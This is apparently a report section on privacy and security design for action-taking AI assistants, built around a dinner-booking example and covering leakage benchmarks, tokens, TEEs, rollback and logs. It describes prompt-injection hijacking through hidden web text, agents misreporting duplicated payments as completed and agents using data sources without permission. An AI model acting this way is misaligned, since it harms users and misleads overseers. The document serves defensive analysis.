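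Disclosures can be concentrated early in an exchange. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed exchanges among AI agents over 20 turns and found that 60.5% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, so shortening the exchanges would have prevented relatively few disclosures. The total can still grow over many separate tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, a small model had wrongly disclosed about 26% of the personal attributes in the test at least once, and that training kept the figure below 5%.

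### How often assistants disclose too much

*AgentDAM*, an early 2025 benchmark by Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a forum, a shop and a software development site. Each task came with a conversation or document containing facts the agent needed and private facts it did not need. For example, one agent asked to comment on a colleague's code also saw a chat about someone's upcoming absence, and mentioned the absence in its public comment.

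GPT-4o leaked in 36.2% of the tasks. A privacy instruction with worked examples cut this to 8.5%, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%. The models are old, but the differences between types of task are still useful. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, compared with 1 of the 26 for adding a product to a wishlist. Free text leaves more room for unnecessary facts, so the dinner invitations probably need closer checking than a booking form with a few fixed fields.

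Zharmagambetov and colleagues also concluded that asking a model whether it should share something makes it look more careful than it is in practice. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because the supporting table seems to list task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. When the privacy scores from their main results are used, GPT-4o did look more careful when questioned than when acting (91.5% against 63.8%), but Llama 3.3 looked less careful (81.7% against 88.2%). The safer conclusion is that a model's answers about privacy do not reliably predict its actions.

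Two benchmarks from 2026 cover personal assistants more directly. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, a to-do list and other apps. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9% of the 117 scenarios. In one run, with no attacker involved, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update, and it sent all twelve, including errands with the vet and the plumber.

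How well a model did the task was a poor predictor of how often it leaked information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Refusals also lowered some leakage rates. GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of scenarios and leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios, or 32.4% of those it attempted.

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking. They ran each task five times with 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The table shows six of these combinations.

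| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

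The same model leaked noticeably more in one framework than in another, so testing the model alone would not be enough. A single clean run is also weak evidence, because four more runs raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points.

The agents were best at protecting data that looks sensitive. Averaged over all 12 combinations, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected, but 84.7% of the personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, both of which a dinner assistant handles constantly.

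These figures are better suited to comparing systems and finding weak points, since none of them estimates how often assistants leak in daily use. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other models leak. Guo and colleagues reworded instructions to tempt the agents and kept only tasks on which a test agent had already leaked.

Agents can disclose facts through clicks and navigation as well as text. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, where oversharing through clicks and navigation was five times as common as through typed text. An agent might type only "glucose test strips" but click on a category for divorce parties, which tells the shop something it didn't need to know for the purchase. A release record that lists only messages and form fields would miss this. The models tested, such as GPT-4o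 and o3, date from 2024 and 2025.

### Calls to another company's model

A call to another company's model can release much more data than a search, because models often give better answers with more context. Thirty facts about the guests would fit easily into one prompt. An app may have an ordinary reason to switch from Apple's models to an outside one. For example, Apple says its PCC model accepts about 32,000 tokens of context, and a task involving long email threads could exceed that.

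Apple tells developers that PCC's guarantees "don't carry over" when an app sends data to another provider. That provider's data practices then apply, and Apple advises developers to disclose this to users. The outside model might also run in a TEE, but the phone or the app would need to check its attestation separately.

Apple's own software also has such a route. Under Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI's policies apply when a user signs in with a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI may log requests and attachments and use them for training. Apple collects the number of requests and their approximate size. Apple may add more such routes. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reports that a test version of iOS 27 contained code to let users choose Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT for Siri queries, a feature Apple left out of its June keynote. A threat model should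 give each outside model its own entry, even if users reach them all through Siri.

### Ways to send less

Data minimisation means using and sharing only the data a task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles to it in AI agents: it is hard to tell what a request in ordinary language requires, the model's context mixes needed and unneeded facts, and tools often have broader access than the task requires.

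The table applies several methods to the search with 512 equally likely profiles.

| Method | What the search service receives | Bits revealed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full query | Diet, district and budget | 9 | None |
| Redacting names | The same three values, without anyone's name | 9 | The filter may remove something the search needs |
| Generalised query | One of 2 diet groups, 4 areas and 2 price bands | 4 | Less precise results |
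| Local filtering | One of 4 areas | 2 | Many more results to process |
| Private retrieval | An encrypted or disguised lookup | 0 | More computation and a suitable database |

The number of bits measures only what the three fields reveal. Redacting names doesn't change that number, but makes the profile harder to link to a person. With local filtering, the assistant requests all restaurants in an area and applies the diet and budget filters itself, on the phone or inside the TEE.

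The assistant must then avoid revealing the missing facts through its next step. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that choosing one of k pages can reveal up to log2(k) bits, so opening one menu out of 16 could reveal 4 bits. They reduced this leak by having the agent fetch a fixed set of pages and choose among them locally. The restaurant that gets the booking will still learn that the host chose it.

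Private information retrieval hides which database entry a user looks up. One classic version uses two servers that hold identical copies of the database and are run by organisations that do not share the requests they receive. To fetch record 5, the phone picks a random set of records, such as 2, 5 and 7, and sends that list to one server. It sends the other server the same list with record 5 removed, or added if the random set did not include it. Each server combines the records on its list with exclusive-or, an operation in which two identical values cancel out, and returns the result. When the phone combines the two replies the same way, records 2 and 7 cancel and only record 5 remains. Neither list on its own reveals which record the phone wanted.

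Private retrieval works well for looking up a known entry. Apple, for example, uses a form of it for image lookups. An open web search is harder because the service has to interpret and rank text. Private retrieval also does not hide that somebody made a lookup, or when.

Removing data can help the assistant as well as protect the user, provided that whoever removes it understands the task. Automatic redaction can remove too much. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model edit each message before it was sent, leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the editing model lacked information about what the task needed. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant facts by hand before a task began, task success rose by up to 17.9%.

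A local program can also filter data before it reaches the model. *Minim* (2026) describes one that trims web pages for an agent. By the paper's own measures, leakage was 10.1% of the level with full pages, while the agent received about 95% of the page elements the task needed. This would be particularly useful when the model belongs to another company.

Privacy instructions to the model have had mixed results. Goel and Gurevych tested three, including one that made the agent name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing. Among attempted tasks, leakage fell by 33 to 36 percentage points and the messages became more complete. But Gurung and colleagues found that a privacy instruction had inconsistent effects on web searches, and Roh and colleagues found that one could make oversharing worse. The results may differ because an agent can review a single message to a known recipient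 more easily than a long series of searches and clicks, each of which depends on what it has already read.

Instructions are even less effective when a website asks for more data than it needs. Dong and colleagues added text claiming, for example, that an audit required the user's age and income. Their strictest privacy instruction reduced the share of sessions with a disclosure from 66.7% to 26.7%. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that when agents lack information, they may look for it in sources they have no permission to use. Checking data at submission prevented most unauthorised disclosure without further reducing task success. For the dinner, such a check would compare each field with its purpose and destination, and block a "reason for visit" field that contained the purpose of the business meeting.

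### Access tokens and where to keep them

An assistant needs authority as well as data to act for the user. It usually holds this authority as an access token, a string that a service issues after the user signs in and approves the assistant. The assistant sends the token with each request, so it never needs the user's password. Under OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard, a token has a scope, which defines what it permits (for example, reading the calendar but not sending mail), and usually an expiry time.

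Scopes are often much broader than the task. A permission to send mail typically covers any message to any address, while the dinner requires only five invitations. The service enforces only the scope, so an action check on the user's side has to limit the assistant to those five invitations.

Expiry limits how long a stolen access token works, perhaps to an hour. But many services also issue a refresh token, which is more valuable to a thief because a program can use it to get new access tokens for weeks or months. A thief can also do damage that continues after the token expires, such as creating a mail-forwarding rule.

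A plain token works for anyone who has a copy. To prevent this, a service can bind the token to a cryptographic key. The assistant's software must then sign each request or otherwise prove that it holds the private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. Apple lets developers bind a key to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of its chips, so that nobody can export it even from a compromised device. If a program needs a token only briefly, Apple recommends destroying it after use rather than keeping it encrypted in memory.

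Key binding protects against the use of copied tokens but not against misuse by the assistant itself. A hijacked model can request an action without access to the token or the key. If the checks allow the action, the assistant's own software attaches the token and signs the request as usual.

Designers can keep credentials in three places, and the choice changes what a thief can do more than what a hijacked model can do. In the last row of the table, the restaurant company stores the user's login and card details, and the assistant only opens the right page for the user to finish the task.

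| Where the credential stays | What a thief could do | What a hijacked model could do |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone, bound to a hardware key | Malware could use it while running on the phone but could not copy the key | Request anything the phone's checks allow |
| In a TEE in a data centre | An operator who defeats the hardware, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software, could take or use the credentials of many users | Request anything the attested checks allow, even while the phone is off |
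| With the outside service | Someone who breaches the service could take what it stores for all its customers | Prepare a misleading booking, which the user still has to complete |

For the dinner, the phone is a good place to keep the mail credential because the host is available to confirm the invitations. A task that runs overnight needs a credential in the cloud. The phone could keep the long-lived refresh token and give the TEE only a short-lived token with a narrow scope. An attacker who broke into the cloud server would get one task's authority instead of months of access. However, the task would stop if the token expired before the phone was available to renew it.

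Some designs add a separate service that approves and signs each action, and that service would normally receive the data too. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) proposes sending it only a digest, a short fingerprint of the identifying value, which a program computes where the data already is. The service could then authorise an invitation without learning the guest's address. The digest must include a secret random value, because the service could otherwise compute the digests of likely addresses and look for a match.

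When a task passes through several agents, tokens also fail to convey what the user wanted. Forough and colleagues found no standard way to prove that the final action stayed within the scope the user originally approved.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payments need stronger evidence of consent, because somebody has to bear the loss if the user disputes a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to provide this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised.

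In the version Google first published, a purchase made while the user is present relies on a cart mandate. The merchant signs the contents and the price, and the user then approves them with a key on their own device. If the user will be away, they can sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which records that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

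For the dinner, a cart mandate could specify the restaurant, Thursday evening, a table for six and a £50 deposit. If an attacker changed the deposit to £400 after the host signed, the signature would no longer match and the payment companies could reject the charge. If the attacker changed it before the host signed, the signature would be valid, and the host's only protection would be noticing the amount on the screen.

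The signature proves that someone with access to the host's key approved those exact terms. This is better evidence than a token, which shows only that the assistant had general permission to act. The signature does not prove that the host read the terms, that the phone displayed them correctly, or that the assistant chose the restaurant for good reasons.

An intent mandate is weaker evidence about any particular purchase. If the host signs for "a restaurant in the centre, deposit up to £50", hidden text on a web page could steer the model to an attacker's restaurant that charges exactly £50. Every signature would be valid and the payment would be within the limit. Narrower conditions, such as a list of acceptable restaurants, would help but would leave the assistant less freedom to find a table.

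A mandate also releases data to whoever can read it. If the restaurant can see the £50 limit, it knows how much the host will accept and may set the deposit accordingly. Including the allergy as a condition would give the recipient a signed record of Mike's health. The mandate should contain only the terms that someone has to enforce, and the limit should go only to the party that checks it.

### When the outside service is attested too

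An outside service could run in its own TEE. The user's phone or the assistant could then check the service's software before sending it anything, and the boundary would extend to that service. This could be a large improvement for a restaurant search, because a program can answer the query without any person reading it. Under the usual hardware assumptions, attested code that kept no queries would protect the user's diet, district and budget from the company that runs the search.

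Using a TEE helps less with the booking because staff have to read it. A TEE could hide the allergy from the company that hosts the booking system, but the cooks still need to know about it, and a waiter can repeat it. The attested software could also pass customer data to a marketing company.

Attestation also doesn't make the service's answers true. The restaurant might wrongly list a dish as free of Sichuan pepper, so the host would still need to ask the restaurant directly. Asking discloses the allergy again, this time to someone who can check the ingredients.

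## Handling memory, repeated actions and logs

When the host plans another dinner next month, the assistant should remember Mike's allergy, track which guests haven't replied, and not book anything twice. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) cannot do this alone because it is stateless by design and keeps no data from one request to the next. Any information Siri needs later has to be stored elsewhere, and that store needs its own entry in the threat model.

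Forough and colleagues point out that conversation histories, document stores and records of past sessions grow indefinitely, without explicit limits on what they cover. An attacker who breaks into an assistant's memory may get years of requests, rather than just the ones a stateless server is handling at that moment. A leaked preference harms the user's privacy, and a lost or altered record of completed actions can make the assistant repeat them.

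### Where to keep the memory

Apple keeps the user's personal context on the phone, which sends the server only what each request needs. The server's operator never holds all of this context, but the assistant cannot use it while the phone is off.

A provider can instead store the memory in the cloud, encrypted with a key that stays on the user's devices. Knodel and colleagues explain that end-to-end encrypted messaging works this way, since users' devices create and store the secret keys and the platform can't access them. The model still needs readable text, so the phone must either decrypt the relevant parts and send them to a TEE, or give the TEE a key only for the duration of the task.

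The third option is sealing, in which the TEE encrypts its own state and stores the ciphertext on an ordinary disk. In the basic form, the key is specific to one device, which is awkward for a cloud service with thousands of servers. The cloud service can instead use a key service that gives the key to any TEE with an approved measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over a cloud administrator's account could grant themselves access by editing the key service's policy. They were discussing model weights, but the same edit would expose users' memories. Running the key service inside a TEE removes that risk, but is harder to build because some enclaves have no persistent storage.

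| | On the device | In the cloud, key on the device | Sealed to a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The user, and malware on the phone | The user's devices, and any TEE they share it with | Approved code, and anyone who can change the key policy |
| After a server update | Still readable | Still readable | Readable only if the key policy accepts the new version |
| How the user can confirm deletion | Delete the data and any synced copies | Destroy every copy of the key | Rely on the attested code to destroy the key |
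| Use while the phone is off | No | Only with a key the phone has lent | Yes |

Updating the software changes its measurement, so if the key to sealed memory is tied to the old measurement, the new version can't read the memory. The provider could release the key to any version it has signed, but then a court that compelled the provider to sign a spying version would get the user's whole history as well as future requests. It would be safer to have the user's phone approve each new version before that version receives the key.

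Deletion is hard to prove in any cloud design, since an operator can always keep a copy of the ciphertext. Destroying the key makes those copies useless. The user can destroy it if it exists only on their devices. With sealed storage, the attested code has to destroy it. If each user's key is part of the sealed state, an operator who kept an old copy of the disk could restore the key along with the memory.

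Meta's assistant Muse shows why the type of storage needs checking. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that every Muse user gets a personal virtual machine, and that an option to shut out Meta itself was still to come in late September. An ordinary virtual machine separates users from each other but not from the operator. Meta could also train its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opted out.

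### Restoring an old copy

In a rollback attack, an operator who cannot read the assistant's memory replaces it with an older version. Suppose the assistant may pay one deposit for the dinner and keeps the count in sealed storage. After it pays, the count is one. The operator then restarts the server with that morning's copy, in which the count is zero, so the assistant can pay again. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025) explains that a restarted TEE can check that it wrote the stored state but not that the state is current. Unlike DDRop, which made a processor use stale data in memory, this attack needs no special hardware, because the operator already controls the disk.

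The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in trusted hardware that can go up but never down. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The software hashes the entire stored state, combines the hash with the counter's current value, and signs the result. On restart, it compares the value in the saved state with the counter. If the operator restores version 41 when the counter reads 42, the software rejects it.

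Early versions of Intel's SGX included monotonic counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not. A confidential virtual machine therefore needs a separate security chip or a counter service, and the operator must not be able to reset either one.

The user's phone can also act as a witness. After each change, the TEE sends the phone the new version number and digest, and the phone will not continue with an older version. This doesn't protect changes made while the phone is off. If the assistant makes four changes overnight, the operator can undo all four before the phone reconnects. A witness run by another organisation could cover that period, but the assistant would have to stop whenever it couldn't reach that witness.

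An operator can crash the server at any moment, so the order of operations matters too. If the TEE advances the counter before saving the new state, a crash between the two steps leaves no valid copy, whereas saving first leaves the old copy valid. Resuming from the old copy is harmless if the assistant has not yet acted in the outside world, so it should record that it is about to book, advance the counter, and only then contact the restaurant.

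A ban on all old copies would also stop legitimate repairs. Burke and colleagues built a system called Rebound that allows authorised rollbacks and records who ordered each one and why. They tested it on software releases but not on AI assistants, and it added less than 5% to the time of complex builds.

### Booking the same table twice

Even an authorised rollback can cause harm, because restoring a server does not undo what it did elsewhere. A crash can have the same effect without a rollback. For example, the server asks the restaurant for a table, and the restaurant records the booking and takes a £50 deposit. The server crashes before saving the reply. When it restarts, it finds an unfinished task and books again, so the host has two tables and has paid £100. A counter would not detect this, because the saved state is the latest one. A malicious operator can cause this failure on purpose,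 without reading any data, by cutting the power or blocking the restaurant's reply.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on an invoice-payment assistant built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. The attacker controlled only the service that supplied receipts, yet obtained two payments from one approval. In the tests for *ACRFence* (2026), all ten runs that restored an agent from a checkpoint produced a duplicate action, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. The restored agent gave its payment a new reference number, so the recipient could not recognise it as a repeat. The test was small and used one model, but the same problem would affect any agent that writes its own reference numbers.

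An assistant could check for an existing booking before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this approach with nine recent models and six simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six stronger models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was delayed in transit, they found nothing, tried again, and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

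Better models cannot fully solve this problem, because a delayed request looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives. Li proved that any assistant that always completes the task after a lost request will also duplicate some delayed requests, unless it knows the maximum delay. Waiting before checking helps only partly. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited as long as an hour got the right result in 84% of runs.

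A unique request identifier, called an idempotency key, works better. The assistant's software creates the key before its first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. The service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of acting twice. Google's *CreateBooking Ready* requires companies that take bookings through its reservation interface to return the original booking when a request is repeated with the same idempotency token, so the user pays only once.

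When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, which is a good reason to have the orchestrator, rather than the model, manage keys.

The software also needs the same key after a crash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. The software can then recreate the key without having stored it. But the key changes if the model rewords the "special requests" field, or if the retry falls in the next time window.

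For actions the user confirms, it is safer to create the key on the phone at the moment of confirmation. The host's approval of one table for six then produces one key, and the restaurant receives that same key no matter how often the server crashes or someone restores an old copy. The orchestrator should also store the exact approved values, because a retry has to match the original request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a proposed internet standard, specifies that a service should return an error if the same key arrives with different contents.

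All of this depends on the outside service honouring the key. According to the proposal, still a draft in October 2026, a client cannot assume that a server will do so. Stripe, PayPal and Square already have their own versions of the key. A service may also delete old keys and then treat a late retry as a new request. The threat model should therefore record, for each action, whether the service honours keys and for how long.

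If it does not, the assistant should ask the user when it is unsure. In Li's tests, the stronger models duplicated fewer actions when they could not look up the result (13%) than when they could (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human.

### Tamper-evident logs

A host who finds two deposits on a bank statement will want to know what the assistant did. A log can provide the answer, provided that nobody has edited it. Software can make edits detectable by linking the records in a hash chain:

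h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

Here H is a hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose record 1 is the restaurant search, record 2 the booking and record 3 the invitations. If someone later changes the deposit in record 2, h_2 changes, and so does h_3. Anyone who has the original h_3 can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. The same check reveals a deleted or reordered record.

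The check works only if the latest hash comes from a source the operator cannot alter. An operator who controlled both the records and the hashes could change record 2 and recalculate the hashes from that point on. To prevent this, the TEE can sign each new hash or send it to the phone.

A signature does not show that the log is complete. If the log has five records, the operator can present only the first three with the genuine signed h_3, and the shortened chain will pass verification. The missing two might include the second deposit. This is another form of rollback, and the remedy is again a counter or a witness that tracks how many records there should be.

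The chain also does not make a record true. Burke and colleagues argue that auditors should not rely on an application's own log, because a faulty or malicious application can omit, reorder or misstate operations. Rebound's log comes from a separate attested monitor that every change must pass through. In an assistant, the program that carries out tool calls should write the log, as Omega's platform does, because the model's account is unreliable. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Even an accurate log shows only that the restaurant's system replied "confirmed", not that the restaurant is holding a table.

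A detailed log is also a sensitive record of the user's life, so it needs the same protection as the assistant's memory. Deleting a record breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and build the chain from the encrypted records. The user can then destroy the key to one record and still verify the others.

### Investigating harm without reading requests

If only the user can read the log, the provider has little to examine when an assistant causes harm or someone uses it for fraud. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, which runs in TEEs, and promised that Meta would not save the conversations or be able to read them. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC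 that this creates an accountability gap. Someone who received harmful medical advice, for example, would have no transcript to support a complaint. The Decoder's *Meta AI gets a private mode* notes that Mark Zuckerberg did not address how Meta would detect misuse.

Actions leave more evidence than advice. After an assistant books a dinner, the restaurant has a record of the booking and the guests have their invitations. But those records do not show whether the host asked for the booking, a stranger's hidden text caused it, or the model made a mistake. The victim may also be someone other than the user, such as a person who receives a fraudulent message from an assistant and has no access to the sender's log.

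Apple gives the record to the user as an exportable Apple Intelligence Report. This protects privacy well, but the user must already have turned the report on, and Apple warns that it may miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. Apple's description mentions requests to models but not the actions that apps then take, so the report might not explain a double booking. The report also doesn't help against a user who is deliberately causing harm, because that user has no reason to share it.

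Automated checks can address some deliberate misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that a provider could prevent misuse without collecting chats by making every request pass through safety filters and access controls. For instance, if a user asked the assistant to send the same investment offer to 500 strangers, a filter inside the TEE could refuse the request without revealing it to anyone.

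The dispute is sharper when the filter reports what it finds. Even a single alarm linked to an account releases information about the account holder, and a provider could later widen the filter from fraud to political speech. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a technical limit in which the provider and the monitored party both sign a plan defining what an open-source model running inside an attested TEE may look for. Both must also sign any change to the plan. A forum post on the same approach, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, presents it as a relaxation of zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no customer data. The approach would suit a large business customer that can negotiate the plan, but an ordinary user would probably have to sign whatever the provider offered.

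Filters also make mistakes, which are hard to review if the provider keeps no record. In his 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that confidential computing can support strong safeguards without routine human access to user data. But he lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges, and describes the whole area as open.

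With disclosure by consent, the user sends the provider the relevant part of the log after something goes wrong. If the TEE signed the hashes, the provider can check that the user has not edited the records. This suits the double booking, because the host wants an explanation and a refund. But the log may mention Mike's allergy, so the user should be able to withhold individual records while still proving that the rest are genuine. Someone using the assistant for fraud would refuse to disclose anything.

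In their 2026 public statements, providers explain more clearly how they prevent themselves from accessing user data than how they would investigate misuse. Cohere's *Security Model* for encrypted inference lists Cohere among the parties that customers do not have to trust. Apple collects limited request data from Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and may gather aggregate trends about content from users who share analytics, but neither could identify one person's misuse.

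At launch, Meta's Incognito Chat accepted only text and allowed five web searches per prompt, each of at most 100 characters, Tech Times reported. This meant that at most 500 characters per prompt could leave through search, even if the user or a hidden instruction asked for more. An assistant that books tables and writes to guests needs looser limits. If a user's fraudulent messages get past the assistant's filters, the provider may learn of them only when a recipient complains.

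## Writing the boundary statement and judging published ones

A boundary statement is a written list of a system's assets and, for each safeguard, the adversary it keeps out, where it works, the conditions it depends on and the evidence for it. A recipient who complains about an assistant's message usually knows nothing about the machines that handled it, and the user may know little more. Both can use the statement to find out where protection ended.

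### How to write the statement

The data-flow diagram supplies the rows, and the writer then works through four steps.

1. List every asset at every machine it reaches. An asset that changes form gets a new row, so Mike's allergy appears once in a message and again in the search for restaurants without Sichuan pepper. Authority is an asset too, such as the mail credential or the power to pay a deposit.
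2. Write a guarantee for each row in the five-part form: asset, property, adversary, place and condition.
3. Ask what would stop that adversary from breaking the guarantee on purpose, and label the row "hardware", "software checks", "contract" or "none".
4. Record the evidence for the label and the date of that evidence.

A row gets the label "hardware" if a chip blocks the adversary and the user's device can confirm this through attestation. It gets "software checks" if a program blocks the adversary, and the writer should add whether anyone attests that program. "Contract" means the adversary could break the guarantee but has promised not to or has a legal duty not to. "None" means nothing blocks the adversary. When a guarantee needs two protections at once, the row takes the weaker label.

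The table gives the main rows for the dinner example and omits the conditions. It assumes that the orchestrator runs on the phone, that Apple's largest model plans the task in Google Cloud, and that the restaurant's app can complete a booking.

| Where the asset is | Guarantee | Support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's phone | Other apps cannot read the messages or take the mail credential | Software checks | The phone's operating system, which nobody attests to the host |
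| Apple's servers in Google Cloud | A Google administrator working remotely cannot read the excerpts | Hardware | The attestation that the phone checks |
| The same servers | A person who opens the machine cannot read the excerpts | Contract | Google's control of its own buildings |
| The tool call on its way to the phone | Google cannot change the recipients or the deposit | Hardware | The same attestation |
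| The tool call on the phone | Hidden text in an invitation cannot add a recipient | Software checks | Apple's description of its risk-based confirmation |
| Apple's search service | Apple does not link the query to the host's account | Contract | Apple's October 2026 notice |
| Apple's older Siri servers | They do not receive a copy of the invitations | None established | A 2025 test of the older Siri found such copies |
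| The booking company | It uses the name, time and allergy only for the booking | Contract | The company's terms |
| The guests' phones | Guests and their own assistants keep the invitation to themselves | None | None |
| The restaurant's own records | Staff delete the note about the allergy after the dinner | None | None, since the host never asked for this |

Hardware supports two of the ten rows, and both depend on the same servers. Those servers also need a row with a weaker label, because interposer attacks such as DDRop can defeat the chip's protection.

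A reader can judge a claim about one asset by checking what protects that asset in each row of the table. Software protects the information about Mike's allergy on the phone, hardware protects it during planning, and contracts protect it at the search service and the booking company, but nothing protects it in the kitchen. The table therefore gives good support to the claim "Google's administrators cannot read the allergy while the assistant plans the dinner", but none to "The allergy stays private" for the task as a whole.

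Few users will read ten rows, so the provider also needs a short version. For the dinner, the provider could write: "Google's administrators cannot read your messages while the assistant plans. Your phone checks risky actions before they go out. Apple, the booking company and the restaurant can read what the assistant sends them, and your guests can pass on their invitations."

Rows also go out of date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider may retire a flawed TEE program but forget to withdraw its access to the key service. An attacker can then start the old program, exploit the flaw and obtain the keys. The full statement should include a condition such as "only current versions can obtain keys", and someone has to check it after every update.

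### Three places to draw the line

A provider must decide how much of the table its guarantee will cover. The narrowest choice is the inference server. Attestation can support most of what the provider claims there, the code is comparatively small, and outside researchers can examine it. This boundary suits a service that returns a summary to the phone, or a company that sells only inference to developers who write their own orchestrators. In the dinner example, it leaves out almost everything the guests and the restaurant will notice.

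A wider guarantee covers the server and the action checks. Forough and colleagues sketch such a boundary for a single agent, with one TEE around the model, its local memory, its credentials and the rules for tool calls. External storage and tools are outside the boundary or only partly covered. They present this as a concept, not an existing product. The main advantage of the wider boundary is that the provider controls everything inside it, including the last point at which anyone can stop a release. The provider can test the checks with hostile calls and take responsibility when they fail. The drawbacks are that there is more code to attest and more ways for it to fail.

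The widest boundary covers the whole task, including the recipients. This is closest to what people care about, since Mike gains little from knowing which machine leaked his allergy. But the provider cannot control a waiter or a guest, so a guarantee that depends on them would be worth very little.

The provider of an assistant that takes actions should therefore guarantee everything up to and including the action checks, then list each release of data beyond them with its recipient and label. The provider can keep that guarantee, and users can see from the list what it doesn't cover.

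### Estimating the risk that hardware does not touch

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows what a provider leaves out if its guarantee stops at the inference server. Suppose an assistant reads 40 items a day that strangers could have written, such as emails, invitations and web pages. One in 1,000 contains hostile instructions, the model follows 2% of those, and the action checks stop 80% of the resulting calls.

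| Step | Calculation | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted items read | 40 × 30 | 1,200 |
| Hostile items | 1,200 × 0.001 | 1.2 |
| Hostile items obeyed | 1.2 × 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Unauthorised actions | 0.024 × 0.2 | 0.0048 |

Among a million users, that is 4,800 unauthorised actions a month. Perfect server hardware would not reduce this number, because none of the actions counted here involves breaking into a server.

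Hardware reduces a separate risk, which can be larger. In the earlier illustration, attackers had compromised 5 of 10,000 servers. A user whose assistant makes 150 requests a month would have about a 7.2% chance of reaching one of them in a given month, or about 72,000 users in a million. If the attackers got in through hardware flaws, perfect hardware would remove that risk but leave the 4,800 actions, so a provider has to estimate both.

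The total is proportional to each rate. Replacing 2% with the lowest and highest success rates from the 2026 public competition (0.5% and 8.5%) would give totals of 1,200 and 20,400 per million users. The total would halve if the checks stopped 90% of bad calls instead of 80%, or if the model obeyed half as many of the hostile items.

The multiplication assumes that the checks work equally well against every attack, including those that fool the model. They may not, especially if the check is another model or a tired user. If the checks stop 80% of bad calls in a laboratory test but only 40% of those from successful real attacks, the total triples to 14,400. A tester should therefore measure the checks on the calls that a hijacked model makes.

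Successful attacks can also cluster, which the average doesn't show. Suppose attackers send everyone the same text each month, and the model follows it for all users in 2% of months and for none in the rest. In a month when the model follows all 1.2 million hostile items, the checks stop 80% of the calls and 240,000 unauthorised actions go through. The average is still 4,800 a month, but a provider facing that pattern needs a way to switch off a tool within minutes. The estimate also counts a stray calendar entry and an emptied bank account as one action each, so a provider should repeat it for each type of action.

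### Three published threat models

The same procedure works on published documents. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describe deployed services, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote a guide for designers of such services. All three documents place the boundary at or near the inference server.

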